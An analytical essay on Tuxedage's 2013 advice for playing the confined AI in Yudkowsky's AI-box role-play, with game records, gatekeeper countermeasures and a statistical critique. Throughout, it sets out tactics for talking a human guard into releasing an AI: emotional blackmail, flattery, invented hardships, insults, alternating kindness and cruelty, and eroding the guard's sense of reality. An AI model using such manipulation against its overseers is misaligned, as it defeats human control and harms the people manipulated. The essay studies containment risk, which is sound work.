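# Tuxedage's advice for playing the AI in AI-box experiments

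## The AI-box game and the posts that contain the advice

An AI-box experiment is a role-play in which two people talk by text. The AI player speaks as an artificial intelligence confined to an isolated computer, and the Gatekeeper can release it. The AI player wins if the Gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out before time runs out. Otherwise, the Gatekeeper wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, devised the game and first played it in 2002. In 2013, a user of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, played several games under the name Tuxedage and published notes on how to play the AI.

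Players usually keep the log, the full text of the conversation, private. The public write-up contains the result, some testimony from both sides and, in Tuxedage's case, advice. Readers have to judge that advice without seeing it in use.

### The question behind the game

*Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) is Yudkowsky's account of how the game began. People kept asking him why one could not build an AI and keep it isolated in its computer, where it could do no harm. He would answer that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one) would persuade its human guards to let it out. They usually replied that no words could persuade a person who had firmly resolved beforehand not to be persuaded. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself, and to pay his opponent $10 if he failed. He won, and then won a $20 bet against a second opponent, who could not imagine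 anything that even a transhuman AI might say to get out.

A win by the AI player is much stronger evidence than a loss. If an ordinary person can talk his way out in an evening, a superintelligence presumably can too, but a superintelligence might succeed even where the person fails. A win also undercuts the inference from "I can't think of anything that would persuade me" to "nothing would". According to Yudkowsky, someone who can't think of a persuasive argument has only failed to find one so far.

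Tuxedage's games tested something somewhat different, because his opponents did not hold the belief that Yudkowsky had set out to refute. The three Gatekeepers he faced as AI player in September 2013 gave an "oracle" AI, one that only answers questions, a 30%, 99% and 50% chance of beating them. They gave Tuxedage himself a 1% chance (which the first of them raised to 10% after hearing about his earlier games), 2% and less than 1%. They doubted that a human could do it. So his games were less a test of whether boxing an AI is safe than of how far one person can persuade another who is on guard. He came close to saying so himself after his two losses that month, when he said that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played people who already believed they could lose to a real AI, and that he was not sure he had changed anything.

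### Rules that favour the Gatekeeper

Datawitch summarizes Yudkowsky's rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The Gatekeeper has to talk to the AI player for two full hours. The AI player cannot lose before then except by conceding, and the game continues after two hours if the Gatekeeper is willing to keep talking (Datawitch's lasted about four hours). The AI player has no ethical constraints within the conversation and may lie and make threats, provided that these stay inside the fiction.

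The rules forbid real-world bribes and threats of physical harm, and a promise the AI makes in the story does not bind the person playing it. The Gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words does not count. People who hear about the game still tend to guess that a bribe was involved. In a comment on *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), an anonymous LessWrong post, JGWeissman reminded the poster that the AI player may not offer any real-world consideration, and quoted Yudkowsky's assurance that he had not bribed anyone.

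The AI player's one real power is to supply much of the backstory. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. This power worried one of Tuxedage's opponents enough that he negotiated its removal before the game.

The Gatekeeper doesn't have to be reasonable. He can drop out of character, or admit that he has no answer to an argument and still refuse to let the AI out. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* described the obvious plan, which is to decide in advance to meet every offer with the same polite refusal, and said the game is then "basically being bored for two hours". The Gatekeeper in the game that the post describes found it uninteresting and declined to write a summary.

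Yudkowsky never claimed that the contest was fair. In the passage of his rules that Datawitch quotes, he explains that the two parties are trying to resolve a disputed question, and that if one of them has no chance of winning, that is a legitimate answer. The imbalance means that the AI player needs more than debating skill, since the Gatekeeper can lose the debate and still win the game. The AI player has to get the other person to say words that he is free to withhold, and may have promised himself, or bet money, that he would never say. This is why people want advice on how to do it.

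### Three posts from 2013

Tuxedage published the first post, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)*, on 21 January 2013, after losing as the AI player to a Gatekeeper called MixedNuts. It contains most of his general advice. He also wrote that the defeat had convinced him that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy". He said at the time that he would never play again.

About seven months later, in early September, Tuxedage reported two games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He played the first as the Gatekeeper, so only the second, against a LessWrong regular called SoundLogic, was a win as the AI player. He says he broke his vow because SoundLogic offered him $20 to play and another $40 if he won, and because he felt it would be bad to keep saying the game was easy without a win to back it up. The post has a section of advice for each role. He introduces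 the advice by saying that in January he had already said most of what he wanted to say, and that his tactics were refined versions of the earlier ones. He offers them as tactics that had worked for him and doesn't claim they are the only ones.

In the same post, Tuxedage is much less confident than in the January claim he was defending. He writes that Gatekeepers hardly need advice, since they should win by default and any exception is "a statistical anomaly". He tells AI players that they are playing an "impossible" game and should not feel bad about losing. This is hard to reconcile with "ridiculously easy". He may mean that a well-prepared AI player has a much better chance than people suppose, though the Gatekeeper should still usually win, but he never puts it that way.

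The third post, *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*, is dated 27 September 2013. After Tuxedage beat SoundLogic, many people challenged him. He accepted the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether he had won by skill or by luck, and lost to both. In the post he reviews his mistakes rather than listing advice. Some of them lead to instructions that correct the two earlier posts, such as making sure that the Gatekeeper has time to stay on after the official end.

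### Tuxedage's changes to the rules

Tuxedage wrote his own version of the rules, dated 4 September 2013. Yudkowsky's version let a Gatekeeper type "k" in reply to everything the AI player wrote, without reading it, and browse or chat elsewhere during the game. Tuxedage banned both and required Gatekeepers to read what the AI player writes and respond to it.

He was closing a gap that outsiders had noticed years before. In one forum comment that Yudkowsky reprints, somebody proposed typing "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Tuxedage thought this violated the spirit of the experiment. It also breaks immersion, the degree to which the Gatekeeper treats the fictional situation as real during the game, and his methods depended heavily on immersion.

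Much of the advice assumes these changes. Tuxedage recommends setting a fast pace from a script of arguments written beforehand, which assumes a Gatekeeper who must keep answering, and he says his added rule helped. The same tactics would be much less effective against a Gatekeeper who is allowed to ignore him. The Gatekeeper still has the basic advantage under Tuxedage's rules, because he can step out of character, and can read and reply to every word and still refuse. Some later players adopted this version, including a poster in *AI Box Experiment* who wanted an opponent to try a new plan on.

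### Why he gave advice and kept the logs

Yudkowsky made secrecy a condition of the first game. He told his opponent that if he won, he did not want to deal with future arguers saying, "Well, but I would have done it differently." His standard rules therefore let the players disclose only the outcome, unless both agree to reveal more.

A commenter under Tuxedage's September post explained the reasoning. People who read a log may see that its tactic would not have worked on them and think they could beat the AI player, forgetting that the player might have used a different tactic against them. This applies especially to Tuxedage's games. When asked what percentage of his arguments he had tailored to SoundLogic, he would only answer "High", so a log of that game would mostly show other readers arguments designed for SoundLogic.

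Readers do react as Yudkowsky feared. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) disclosed enough about a game for readers to judge the Gatekeeper's conduct. In the top-rated comment, a reader recalled Yudkowsky's objection and then said that, if concerned about an unfriendly AI, they "would never do what the Gatekeeper did here".

But a reader who is sure that an argument wouldn't persuade him can still ask whether it would work on somebody else. That is more useful for judging the safety of a box with human guards, since the guard may well be somebody else. Another commenter under Tuxedage's post relied on the same distinction in an exchange about who is likely to lose. The commenter thought that people who can't see how anyone gets persuaded would probably do badly as Gatekeepers, whereas someone who understands the method, and has a reason why it would work on others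 and not on him, may have some grounds for confidence. Yudkowsky's objection is a fair prediction of the way many readers would treat a log, but a weaker argument that careful readers would learn nothing from one.

Privacy seems the better reason for the secrecy rule. In the discussion of Datawitch's game, one of the two players defended the rule by saying that the conversation had included things not fit for posting and would have gone differently if the players hadn't expected privacy. Another commenter added that a Gatekeeper who expects publication has a large extra incentive to refuse, to avoid being known as the sucker who let the AI out. If that is right, a game played for publication is different from a private one and harder for the AI to win, so readers would learn less about private games from its log than they might hope.

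Tuxedage himself also thought it dangerous to elaborate on some of his hints, and his tactics relied on surprise. He came to believe that even general advice had given too much away, because one of the September Gatekeepers had used the earlier write-ups to guess what was coming. He was upset at losing a game that way but did not regret publishing, since he had deliberately put informing readers ahead of winning future games. He had tried to share as much as he could justify about playing the AI well, short of releasing the logs. He told one commenter that he would release them only for a truly absurd sum, and that hiring him for another game would probably cost less.

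The secrecy of the logs made some commenters suspicious. One suggested that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak the winning arguments would look in retrospect. Under Datawitch's post, a more careful sceptic pointed out that when nobody can see the log, a reported win might mean that the Gatekeeper took a bribe, or gave in to spread the word about AI risk. The sceptic proposed that a trusted third party read the log and publicly answer a few questions of this kind.

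Tuxedage had already done something close to this in 2013. MixedNuts, his Gatekeeper from January, read the log of the SoundLogic game, and Alexei, one of the two September winners, read the log of the other. Both confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Tuxedage called MixedNuts only a "sorta independent" authority, which is a fair description because both readers came from the same small circle of players. Their confirmation makes it unlikely that he invented the games or bought the result. But it doesn't show which of his methods worked on the Gatekeeper, which is what a student of the advice most wants to know. For that, outsiders have only the players' own testimony.

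## What Tuxedage told AI players to do

Most of the advice is about preparation. An AI player who follows it spends hours thinking about their particular opponent before the experiment starts.

### Studying the Gatekeeper

Before playing against SoundLogic, Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's personality and reasoning. He wanted to know whether SoundLogic was a utilitarian (someone who judges an action by how much good it does overall) and, if so, what kind, as well as what he thought about AI and what would persuade him that an AI was friendly. The two were strangers, so Tuxedage relied a lot on second-hand information. He then refined his arguments to suit what he had learned. An appeal to the number of lives an AI could save might persuade a utilitarian but have very little effect on someone who cares mainly about keeping his word.

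One reader went further in a comment under Tuxedage's post, claiming that most winning strategies between strong players consist of finding personal information about the Gatekeeper and using it to break him emotionally, but gave no examples. Tuxedage's own examples of what he looked for are milder, since they mostly concern SoundLogic's beliefs.

The AI player's picture of the opponent may be wrong. Tuxedage called misreading Alexei's personality his "first and greatest mistake" in their game. He knew that Alexei was a utilitarian, made several false assumptions based on that, and so expected too much from certain approaches. He misread Alexei even though the two had dealt with each other before. Tuxedage decided that knowing each other handicaps both players, because Alexei had also had a chance to learn his methods.

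Tuxedage also learned from this game to ask about the Gatekeeper's schedule. Alexei had to leave as soon as the official time was up, when Tuxedage still had untried tactics, so Tuxedage resolved that future opponents should have at least four hours free for a two-hour game. He also regretted letting Alexei decide the facts of the fictional world. He refused to blame the defeat on that concession, but the lesson for other AI players is presumably to turn down handicaps, however confident they feel.

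### Writing the script

Tuxedage stresses the script most. He says he cannot overstate how much it helps, because the AI player has no time to think once the game has started. A commenter under the post thought this kind of planning was a good analogue for a real AI's superior intelligence. That seems right to me, within limits, because a human player can't think much faster than the Gatekeeper but can do several hours of thinking before the game.

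To prepare for SoundLogic, he brainstormed for a few hours over several sittings and came up with 30 to 40 "angles of attack". They included logical arguments, pleading, demanding, emotional blackmail and "basilisks", which is LessWrong slang for ideas that harm whoever thinks about them. He then estimated how long each would take and found that at most seven or eight would fit into the game, so much of the work was choosing which to include and in what order. In a later comment, Tuxedage said that many of his less effective arguments were already public, and he linked to pages where a beginner could find them.

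Tuxedage saved his strongest approach for last because it depended on the Gatekeeper losing his sense of reality, which takes time, and because Tuxedage disliked it so much that he wanted to use it only if everything else failed. The risk is that the game ends before he gets to it, which makes the advice about four free hours more important.

Tuxedage also wanted the approaches to reinforce each other, which makes the plan more powerful but also more fragile. In his game against the anonymous Gatekeeper, he found that once the immersion and "flow" had broken, every later approach was weaker because it relied on what had come before.

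Tuxedage's best evidence for sticking to a script is a mistake he made about halfway through the SoundLogic game, when he replaced an approach that was working with one he had made up on the spot. SoundLogic told him afterwards that he had been close to giving in, and that the improvised argument had destroyed the immersion. But this is only evidence against abandoning a working approach too early, and a player who sticks to a failing plan can do just as badly. The anonymous Gatekeeper knew how heavily Tuxedage relied on scripts and deceived him into wasting prepared material for about half the game.

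An AI player also learns little when a script written for one person fails. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a later AI player describes inventing a new strategy and losing with it. The player wonders whether the strategy was bad or just wrong for that Gatekeeper, which can't be determined from one game.

### Immersion and pace

Once play begins, the AI player has to build immersion. Tuxedage never fully explains how he does this. He says in a comment that he acts like an AI, although he reads the rules as letting him say anything. In the September post, he hints that the story can contain more than one level of reality, which might leave the Gatekeeper unsure what level he is on. Tuxedage thinks it would be dangerous to elaborate.

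A discussion of threats under Tuxedage's post shows why he builds immersion before trying anything else. One commenter doubted that a threat could work, since the person playing the Gatekeeper knows that nothing will happen to him. One of the players replied that this was mostly right but had exceptions, and wouldn't say whether any had occurred in their game. Another commenter suggested that a mild threat might work on some people late in the game, when immersion is strong, but that a drastic one would more likely remind the Gatekeeper that he was playing a game, especially if it resembled a familiar LessWrong thought experiment. If so, the same threat can succeed or fail depending on when the AI player makes it.

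One item from January seems to contradict this. A commenter quoted it as saying that breaking immersion and "going meta", or talking about the game itself, is not against the rules, and asked whether this meant offering real-world rewards, which the rules forbid. But a player can go meta without offering rewards. Another commenter imagined an AI player telling a Gatekeeper who worries about AI that refusing to let the AI out would make the danger look smaller to the public. This argument gives the Gatekeeper a real reason to lose without offering him anything. Breaking immersion on purpose to make such an argument is different from breaking it by accident, as Tuxedage did with SoundLogic.

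Tuxedage tells AI players to direct the conversation and never let the Gatekeeper do so. A Gatekeeper who leads the conversation will use the familiar arguments he defends best. The AI player should use arguments so unfamiliar that they produce "Shock and Awe", then move on before the Gatekeeper has had time to examine them. Tuxedage describes his method as rapid arguments and contradictions, a kind of "logical speed chess".

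He also points out that the Gatekeeper has to reply to the AI player, while the AI player doesn't have to reply to the Gatekeeper. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* considered this a flaw in Tuxedage's rules. The AI player could bore the Gatekeeper by answering at random intervals, or overwhelm them with text. The commenter admitted that they would concede after half an hour in front of a blank screen. Tuxedage's advice is much closer to the second tactic. Silence would make little sense for him, because he thinks the time limit works against the AI player, who needs to get through as many approaches as possible.

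Speed can undermine immersion. A story needs time to become absorbing, and a player racing through a list may drop an approach just as it starts to work. Typing fast is also physically difficult. Tuxedage was so nervous against SoundLogic that he had trouble typing as fast as he wanted. A confused Gatekeeper can still say no, so speed can help the AI player only if something else makes refusal uncomfortable.

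Tuxedage tells the AI player to look for a trigger specific to the Gatekeeper. He thinks each person may have a difficult trigger that could be used to control them, but he doesn't believe in an easy one that works on everyone. The script is therefore partly a way to try different approaches and see from the Gatekeeper's reactions which deserve more time. This advice is hard to test, because whenever an AI player loses, one can say that the trigger existed and he didn't find it.

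### Why he preferred emotional appeals

Tuxedage calls emotional trickery "the name of the game". He also prepared logical arguments for SoundLogic, but a purely logical case is easy to resist because the Gatekeeper can lose the argument and still refuse to let the AI out.

A commenter on *AI Box Role Plays* explained why even a sound argument may fail. A real guard could have good reason to open the box if doing so would lead to a better outcome than keeping it shut. Somebody playing a guard wants to win and can ignore those consequences because they are fictional. If the AI player proves that release would save a million fictional lives, the Gatekeeper can accept the proof and still prefer to keep his $40. Sympathy or guilt is harder to ignore, because the Gatekeeper may really feel it even though the AI is imaginary.

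This is also why Tuxedage suspected that good authors would make good AI players. They already know how to make readers sympathize with invented characters, and he tells the AI player to find a way to make the Gatekeeper sympathize with the AI. A commenter under the January post had a similar theory about Yudkowsky, who also writes fiction. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had won by telling very personal stories, which would explain why the logs were secret. Reasonable arguments, the commenter thought, would be too easy for a Gatekeeper to dodge by trolling, and he would care less about the game each time he did it. The commenter admitted that this might be pure projection. The comparison with novelists is also weakened by the fact that people who open a novel usually want it to move them, while the Gatekeeper has come to resist.

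Emotional appeals can also hurt the people involved. Yudkowsky's protocol permits them, but they exploit a real person's feelings. After beating SoundLogic, Tuxedage spent nearly as long on what he called aftercare as he had on the game, making sure that his opponent was all right and explaining what he had done.

### Flattery, invented details and insults

A commenter under the January post quoted three more of its items. The AI player should get the Gatekeeper to genuinely like him through flattery, reveal false information about himself to gain sympathy, and consider using personal insults.

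Tuxedage's advice about false information doesn't make clear whether the AI player should invent a past for the AI or for himself. Inventing one for the AI is ordinary role-play. If the player invented his own past, he would be lying to a real person about himself, which fits badly with the requirement that his lies stay inside the fiction.

The commenter complained that the items contradict each other. For a Gatekeeper like him, the first insult would undo nearly everything that the flattery and the appeals for sympathy had achieved. He wondered whether Tuxedage only meant that a player should be ready to use whichever tactics suit the target. He also asked whether insults were supposed to work by making refusal seem shameful, or by making the conversation so unpleasant that the Gatekeeper would give in to escape the remaining hours. He thought the second would exploit the formal rules of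 the game.

Another commenter replied that the items fit together very well and compared the combination to "traumatic bonding", the attachment that can form when the same person is alternately kind and cruel. The commenter believed this bonding keeps people in abusive relationships, and argued that the method must be generally effective because so many people stay in them. The commenter also took "insult" to mean an attack on something the Gatekeeper is actually insecure about, rather than a playground taunt.

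The reply shows that kindness and cruelty needn't cancel each other out, but it is much weaker as evidence about the game. Abusive relationships usually develop over months or years, often between people who share a home or money, while a Gatekeeper has known the AI player for an evening and can leave when the time is up. The first commenter's reading is more cautious and agrees better with what Tuxedage wrote in September about triggers that differ between people. A player who used the three items as a fixed sequence on everyone would be ignoring that advice.

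### The advice to Gatekeepers

In September, Tuxedage also told Gatekeepers how to defend themselves, and nearly every item answers something he recommends to the AI player.

Tuxedage tells the Gatekeeper to commit in advance to keeping the AI in, whatever happens, and to repeat to himself during the game that he must not lose. This counters the AI player's search for a personal trigger, because even a perfectly tailored argument can't change a decision that doesn't depend on what the AI player writes. Keeping the commitment is difficult, and the repetition is presumably meant to help.

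To counter the AI player's pace, the Gatekeeper should ask questions and steer the argument himself. Tuxedage warns that the more a Gatekeeper defends his position, the further the AI player drives him into a corner. As Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, Tuxedage had just taken the initiative far enough to talk the AI player into staying in the box, which counted as conceding.

Tuxedage advises the Gatekeeper to give half-hearted replies to difficult questions, and reminds them that "illogic is on your side". This weakens rapid arguments and contradictions, since a contradiction puts pressure only on someone who feels obliged to resolve it. His rules also allow this, because they don't require the Gatekeeper to give good replies.

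A gatekeeper who drops out of character counters immersion and any other approach that relies on the story. Tuxedage had never seen rules that forbade this. It may not end the attack, however, because the AI player is also free to continue the argument outside the fiction.

The Gatekeeper must also resist, "at all costs", any sympathy for the AI or for the person playing it. This protects him against emotional appeals, particularly flattery and invented hardships. By including the player, Tuxedage implies that a Gatekeeper may give in out of pity for that person even if he feels nothing for the AI.

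Finally, Tuxedage advises Gatekeepers never to play against friends. A friend already knows much of what an AI player would otherwise have to research, so he can tailor his arguments better, and the Gatekeeper already cares about him. Tuxedage also believed that any sufficiently good AI player would cause emotional damage that put the friendship at risk. His own policy was to play only strangers, even though this gave up a real advantage, and he hesitated before accepting Alexei's challenge because they already knew each other slightly.

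## How the advice fared in play

Tuxedage played the AI six times in 2013 and won three times. This record excludes his win as the Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider.

| Date (2013) | Gatekeeper | Result for Tuxedage | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | MixedNuts | Loss | Yes |
| Early September | SoundLogic | Win | Yes |
| September | Alexei | Loss | Yes |
| September | Anonymous | Loss | Yes |
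| By 14 October | DEA7TH | Win | No, only a comment |
| By 30 December | Anonymous | Win | No, only the result |

All of Tuxedage's advice comes from his first four games, of which he won one. He explained almost nothing about his last two wins, so nobody else can tell whether he won them with the methods he had published.

### The loss to Alexei

Alexei challenged Tuxedage because he couldn't understand how anyone lost as the Gatekeeper. "It's not that hard to say no!" he wrote. The stakes, $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won, would go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They scheduled the game for a week and a half later, and Alexei used the time to study the rules and plan a defence.

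He was worried to find that the AI player might announce a mathematical result that compels anyone who sees it to open the box, and that the rules seemed to oblige the Gatekeeper to treat it as real. The two men tried various amendments, including a story in which the Gatekeeper finds the AI on a computer in the desert, until the rules became unmanageable. In the end they let the Gatekeeper decide the facts of the fictional world. If the AI player argued that 150,000 people died for every day of delay, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world.

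The game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage had put more work into it than into any earlier game, and thought he played better than in the previous two. Alexei turned out to be a very difficult opponent. Tuxedage had expected an easy win because Alexei felt strongly about friendly AI and, he believed, was bad at setting such feelings aside.

This result counts against the advice to research the Gatekeeper, since Tuxedage had beaten a stranger and then misjudged a man he already knew. Research can evidently make an AI player more confident without improving his judgment of the Gatekeeper. But the changed rule makes the lesson less clear, because an appeal to a utilitarian depends on what will happen if the AI stays in the box, and Alexei could change that whenever he liked. Even a correct reading of him might have failed. Alexei said he had come close to losing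 a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules.

Tuxedage also suspected that he would have won if Alexei had been able to stay longer. His other games give this little support. The anonymous Gatekeeper held out for five hours, and MixedNuts held out for six, according to SoundLogic. These two games show that some people can resist for longer than the four hours Tuxedage went on to recommend. They don't show that extra time is useless, because a win ends the game early and long games therefore tend to be losses.

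### The Gatekeeper who had read the advice

The anonymous Gatekeeper played for the same stakes, under Tuxedage's usual rules. He thought the game would be trivial for anyone who didn't take the conversation seriously, so he planned to keep it on subjects he knew he wouldn't take seriously. He says this worked for a long time.

Tuxedage was unprepared for this Gatekeeper, who exploited his reliance on scripts. He had assumed that only the AI player makes elaborate plans, and that Gatekeepers would care more about an instructive experience than about winning. When he finally saw through the deception, he dropped the approaches that weren't working and started making statements he thought the Gatekeeper would be unable to walk away from. The conversation ran to about 17,000 words.

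Tuxedage used what the Gatekeeper calls "a very major and creative exploit". The Gatekeeper says only that it broke no rules and forced him to become personally invested. He now had to think about the arguments, and there was a significant chance he would let the AI out. He identified the exploit just before it was too late. He thinks there is a large chance he would have given in if Tuxedage's earlier posts had been less detailed. Tuxedage agreed that revealing his general approach had "cost me heavily".

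This explanation is specific and both men agree on it, though each had some reason to like it, since with it the winner can be modest and the loser has an excuse. Anyone who uses the advice now may find it harder to surprise the Gatekeeper than Tuxedage did with his early opponents, because the Gatekeeper can look up his tactics.

Saving the strongest approach for last, as Tuxedage advised, may still have been sensible, but it didn't win him any game he described. In the three September games, he beat SoundLogic without needing what he had saved, ran out of time against Alexei with tactics still unused, and faced an anonymous Gatekeeper who guessed his final techniques.

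After the September losses, Tuxedage expected the odds to be heavily against him in any future game, since an intelligent Gatekeeper could now recognize his tactics. He then beat DEA7TH over Skype and announced the win in a comment on 14 October. He said there that he would not write the game up properly, because many people had convinced him that he had been "far too leaky with strategy" and had hurt his own chances and those of future AI players. He reported his December win only in a brief update.

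He won both games he played after predicting that he would struggle. If his chance of winning each had fallen to one in four, he would have won both only about 6% of the time. Perhaps his tactics depended less on secrecy than he feared, or he had invented new ones, or the two Gatekeepers were easier to persuade. He had stopped writing up his games, which protected his tactics but left readers unable to find out which explanation is true.

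### What six games can show

Before the September losses, Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous Gatekeeper. If those estimates were right and the games were independent, the probability of losing both was

0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

A player with an even chance of winning each game would lose both 25% of the time. That makes the two losses about 17 times as likely under even chances as under Tuxedage's own estimates.

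However, Tuxedage made the 90% estimate before he agreed to the changed rule, which he believed at the time would reduce his odds only marginally. If the rule cut his chance against Alexei to 60%, the probability of two losses rises to 0.40 × 0.15, or 6%, which is still low. He was probably overconfident, and his own explanation is that beating SoundLogic had made him so.

His full record of three wins in six games gives only a rough idea of how good he was. If the games are treated as independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval for his underlying chance of winning is roughly 12% to 88%.

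Tuxedage's record counts against the view that he was an ordinary player who got lucky. Suppose an ordinary AI player wins 10% of games. Nobody knows the real figure, but Tuxedage and his opponents all thought wins were rare. Such a player would win three or more games out of six only 1.6% of the time. So Tuxedage was probably better than that, but this doesn't mean his advice made him better. He may just have been good at manipulating people and written down what he happened to do.

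Nobody ran control games in which comparable AI players faced comparable Gatekeepers without the advice, so its effect can't be separated from the player's. The nearest thing to a control is SoundLogic's history. He had played the Gatekeeper before and, according to Tuxedage, had won every time, so Tuxedage, using these methods, beat a Gatekeeper whom earlier AI players had failed to beat. But Alexei thought that the other AI players he knew of had played very poorly or hadn't tried very hard. If SoundLogic's earlier opponents were like that, Tuxedage may have won just by making a serious effort.

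The Gatekeepers were also an unusual group, since taking the highest bidders selects for people who are confident, curious and already interested in AI risk. After their games, SoundLogic and the anonymous Gatekeeper each gave Tuxedage a 90% chance of beating an average person, and Alexei gave him 80%, but he has never played an average person. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won by luck and then impressed his opponents through "post-purchase rationalization", since people who have paid for an experience like to think it was worth the money.

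A commenter under the September post suspected that the money explained the results, and that an AI player has no chance once the sum is large enough to matter. Tuxedage had beaten SoundLogic for $40 and lost both of the expensive games, and Yudkowsky had won only one of his three games for higher stakes. Tuxedage doubted that the Gatekeeper's desire to win mattered that much, and SoundLogic had certainly wanted to win too. The stakes in the Alexei game were also smaller than they look, because Alexei already gave money to MIRI and, as he pointed out to Tuxedage, paying MIRI if he lost would change little. One of the expensive games also had a changed rule and the other had a well-informed opponent, so we can't tell from them how much the money mattered.

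### What the games cost the players

MixedNuts had approached the January game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, and afterwards decided this was entirely the wrong way to see it. He knew about the vulnerability that Tuxedage exploited, but hadn't prepared for it because he never expected it to matter. He called the game "emotionally wrecking", though probably worse for Tuxedage than for him, and didn't think he would play Gatekeeper again soon. He did eventually play a second game, and Tuxedage, after reading the log, warned future AI players that MixedNuts was extremely ruthless.

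Other Gatekeepers had a better time. Alexei called his game a "mind-trip" and enjoyed it very much, and SoundLogic thought the manipulation was well worth $40.

Tuxedage seems to have suffered more than most of his opponents. Losing to Alexei "felt horrible" and affected him for days. He thought that trying to damage Alexei's psyche had opened him up to damage himself. He cares a great deal about ethics, and found that planning without regard to it trained him to think in very unpleasant ways. Some of the tactics he invented were within the rules but "manipulative enough to disgust me". He raised his price to $3,000 a game, plus another $3,000 for a win, and hoped nobody would accept.

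Tuxedage held back one tactic from SoundLogic, who learned of it only after conceding. SoundLogic said it would have worked on him if done right, and that he would probably have forgiven Tuxedage eventually, but would have been "really seriously upset at you for a long time". His belief that it would have worked is weak evidence, because he had just lost and was guessing about something that never happened. His reaction is better evidence of the harm that a player must be willing to cause to follow the advice fully.

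### Later AI players

pinkgothic, who won as the AI player in 2015, used Tuxedage's rules and his before-and-after questions, and thanked him for the rules and for the links on his blog. The write-up doesn't credit his tactical advice with the win, but the game is a useful comparison because so much of it is public.

In some ways pinkgothic played as Tuxedage recommends. The day before the game, pinkgothic drafted a rough order of arguments, most of which could lead back to the emotional appeal that it is cruel to keep a thinking being in isolation. pinkgothic played from inside a closet to get away from distractions and feel more like a confined AI. The Gatekeeper also took his role seriously, and pinkgothic thinks this made it harder for him to step out of character.

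Other parts of the game went against the advice. pinkgothic let the Gatekeeper make the first move, and he controlled the pace for about two hours. Near the start, pinkgothic let slip a milder form of the main argument. This felt like a disaster, but pinkgothic later decided it had helped, because the full argument then seemed an obvious conclusion rather than a sudden shock. pinkgothic had also prepared personal information about the Gatekeeper but never used it, and suspects it would have backfired.

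The Gatekeeper, who had put his chance of losing at 0%, gave in after two hours and 32 minutes. An AI player can therefore win without controlling the pace or saving the best argument for last. A neutral reader of the log accepted the win, but worried that the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, had made the Gatekeeper too trusting. Afterwards pinkgothic, who played the AI, was shaking, felt the win owed more to chance than to skill, and doubted there would be another game.

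The player who posted *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* also used Tuxedage's rules. The player warned the Gatekeeper that a program would send him revolting text for the whole session, which the rules would oblige him to read. This was a bluff, as the program didn't exist. The Gatekeeper acknowledged the warning and carried on, and the player, who had prepared almost nothing else, eventually forfeited. Tuxedage had recommended many approaches tailored to one person, but this player relied on a single approach, assumed that disgust works on everybody, and accepted the first volunteer who replied. The player concluded that it was important to choose the Gatekeeper more carefully and to remember how much other minds can differ, which is close to what Tuxedage had written about triggers.

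Another AI player lost in two hours and 20 minutes to a Gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. He would say that the law forbade a test, or that he had to check with a colleague, and the player estimated that this made everything take three times as long. The AI gained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, but never got out. The player said that one needn't reach Tuxedage's standard, but didn't claim to have followed his advice. The defeat supports Tuxedage's advice about pace, although pinkgothic won without it.

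*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes Datawitch's defeat by Ra, who played the AI. The two live together and played by text from separate rooms. The defeat fits Tuxedage's warning against playing friends, but Ra's methods remain secret, so it could equally have had nothing to do with how well they knew each other.

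## What the advice implies about persuasion, and the objections

Tuxedage's advice rests on three claims about people. First, if someone can't imagine an argument that would persuade him, that is poor evidence that none exists. Second, no easy trigger controls everybody, but a difficult one may exist for each person. Third, emotion can work on a Gatekeeper where logic fails. The evidence differs a lot from claim to claim, and a reader can accept one without the others.

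### Failing to imagine a persuasive argument

Alexei came to agree with the first claim even though he won. He told Tuxedage that he had seen no way he could lose, because he couldn't imagine any argument that would persuade him. After the game he called this "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded". He blamed the affect heuristic, which is judging things by how one feels about them. But he described judging an outcome unlikely because he couldn't think of an example, which fits the availability heuristic better.

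SoundLogic also couldn't imagine what class of arguments might move him, but he treated this as a reason to play. He told Tuxedage that it seemed "a glaring hole in my knowledge", though he still thought he would almost certainly win.

The results alone are weak evidence against such confidence. The three September Gatekeepers put their chances of losing at 10%, 2% and (at most) 1%. If those figures were right, the probability that at least one of them would lose was

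1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

Using SoundLogic's first estimate of 1% instead of 10% lowers this to about 4%. One defeat in three games is therefore a mild surprise. The near misses are more informative. Alexei had spent a week and a half looking for ways he might lose, and Tuxedage still used strategies he hadn't considered, which is good evidence that even a careful search can miss arguments that would have some effect.

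All three Gatekeepers also became more pessimistic about facing a real oracle AI. Alexei's estimate of its chance of beating him rose from 99% to over 99.9%, the anonymous Gatekeeper's from 50% to over 80%, and SoundLogic's from 30% to at least 99%. The increases make sense, because an AI should do better than a person who nearly succeeded. SoundLogic may have been too impressed, though. He also raised his estimate that somebody would build artificial general intelligence this century from 40% to 60%, because he now understood better how Yudkowsky thinks and expected him to succeed. A role-play with someone other than Yudkowsky is very little evidence for that. The other two didn't change their estimates of whether it would be built.

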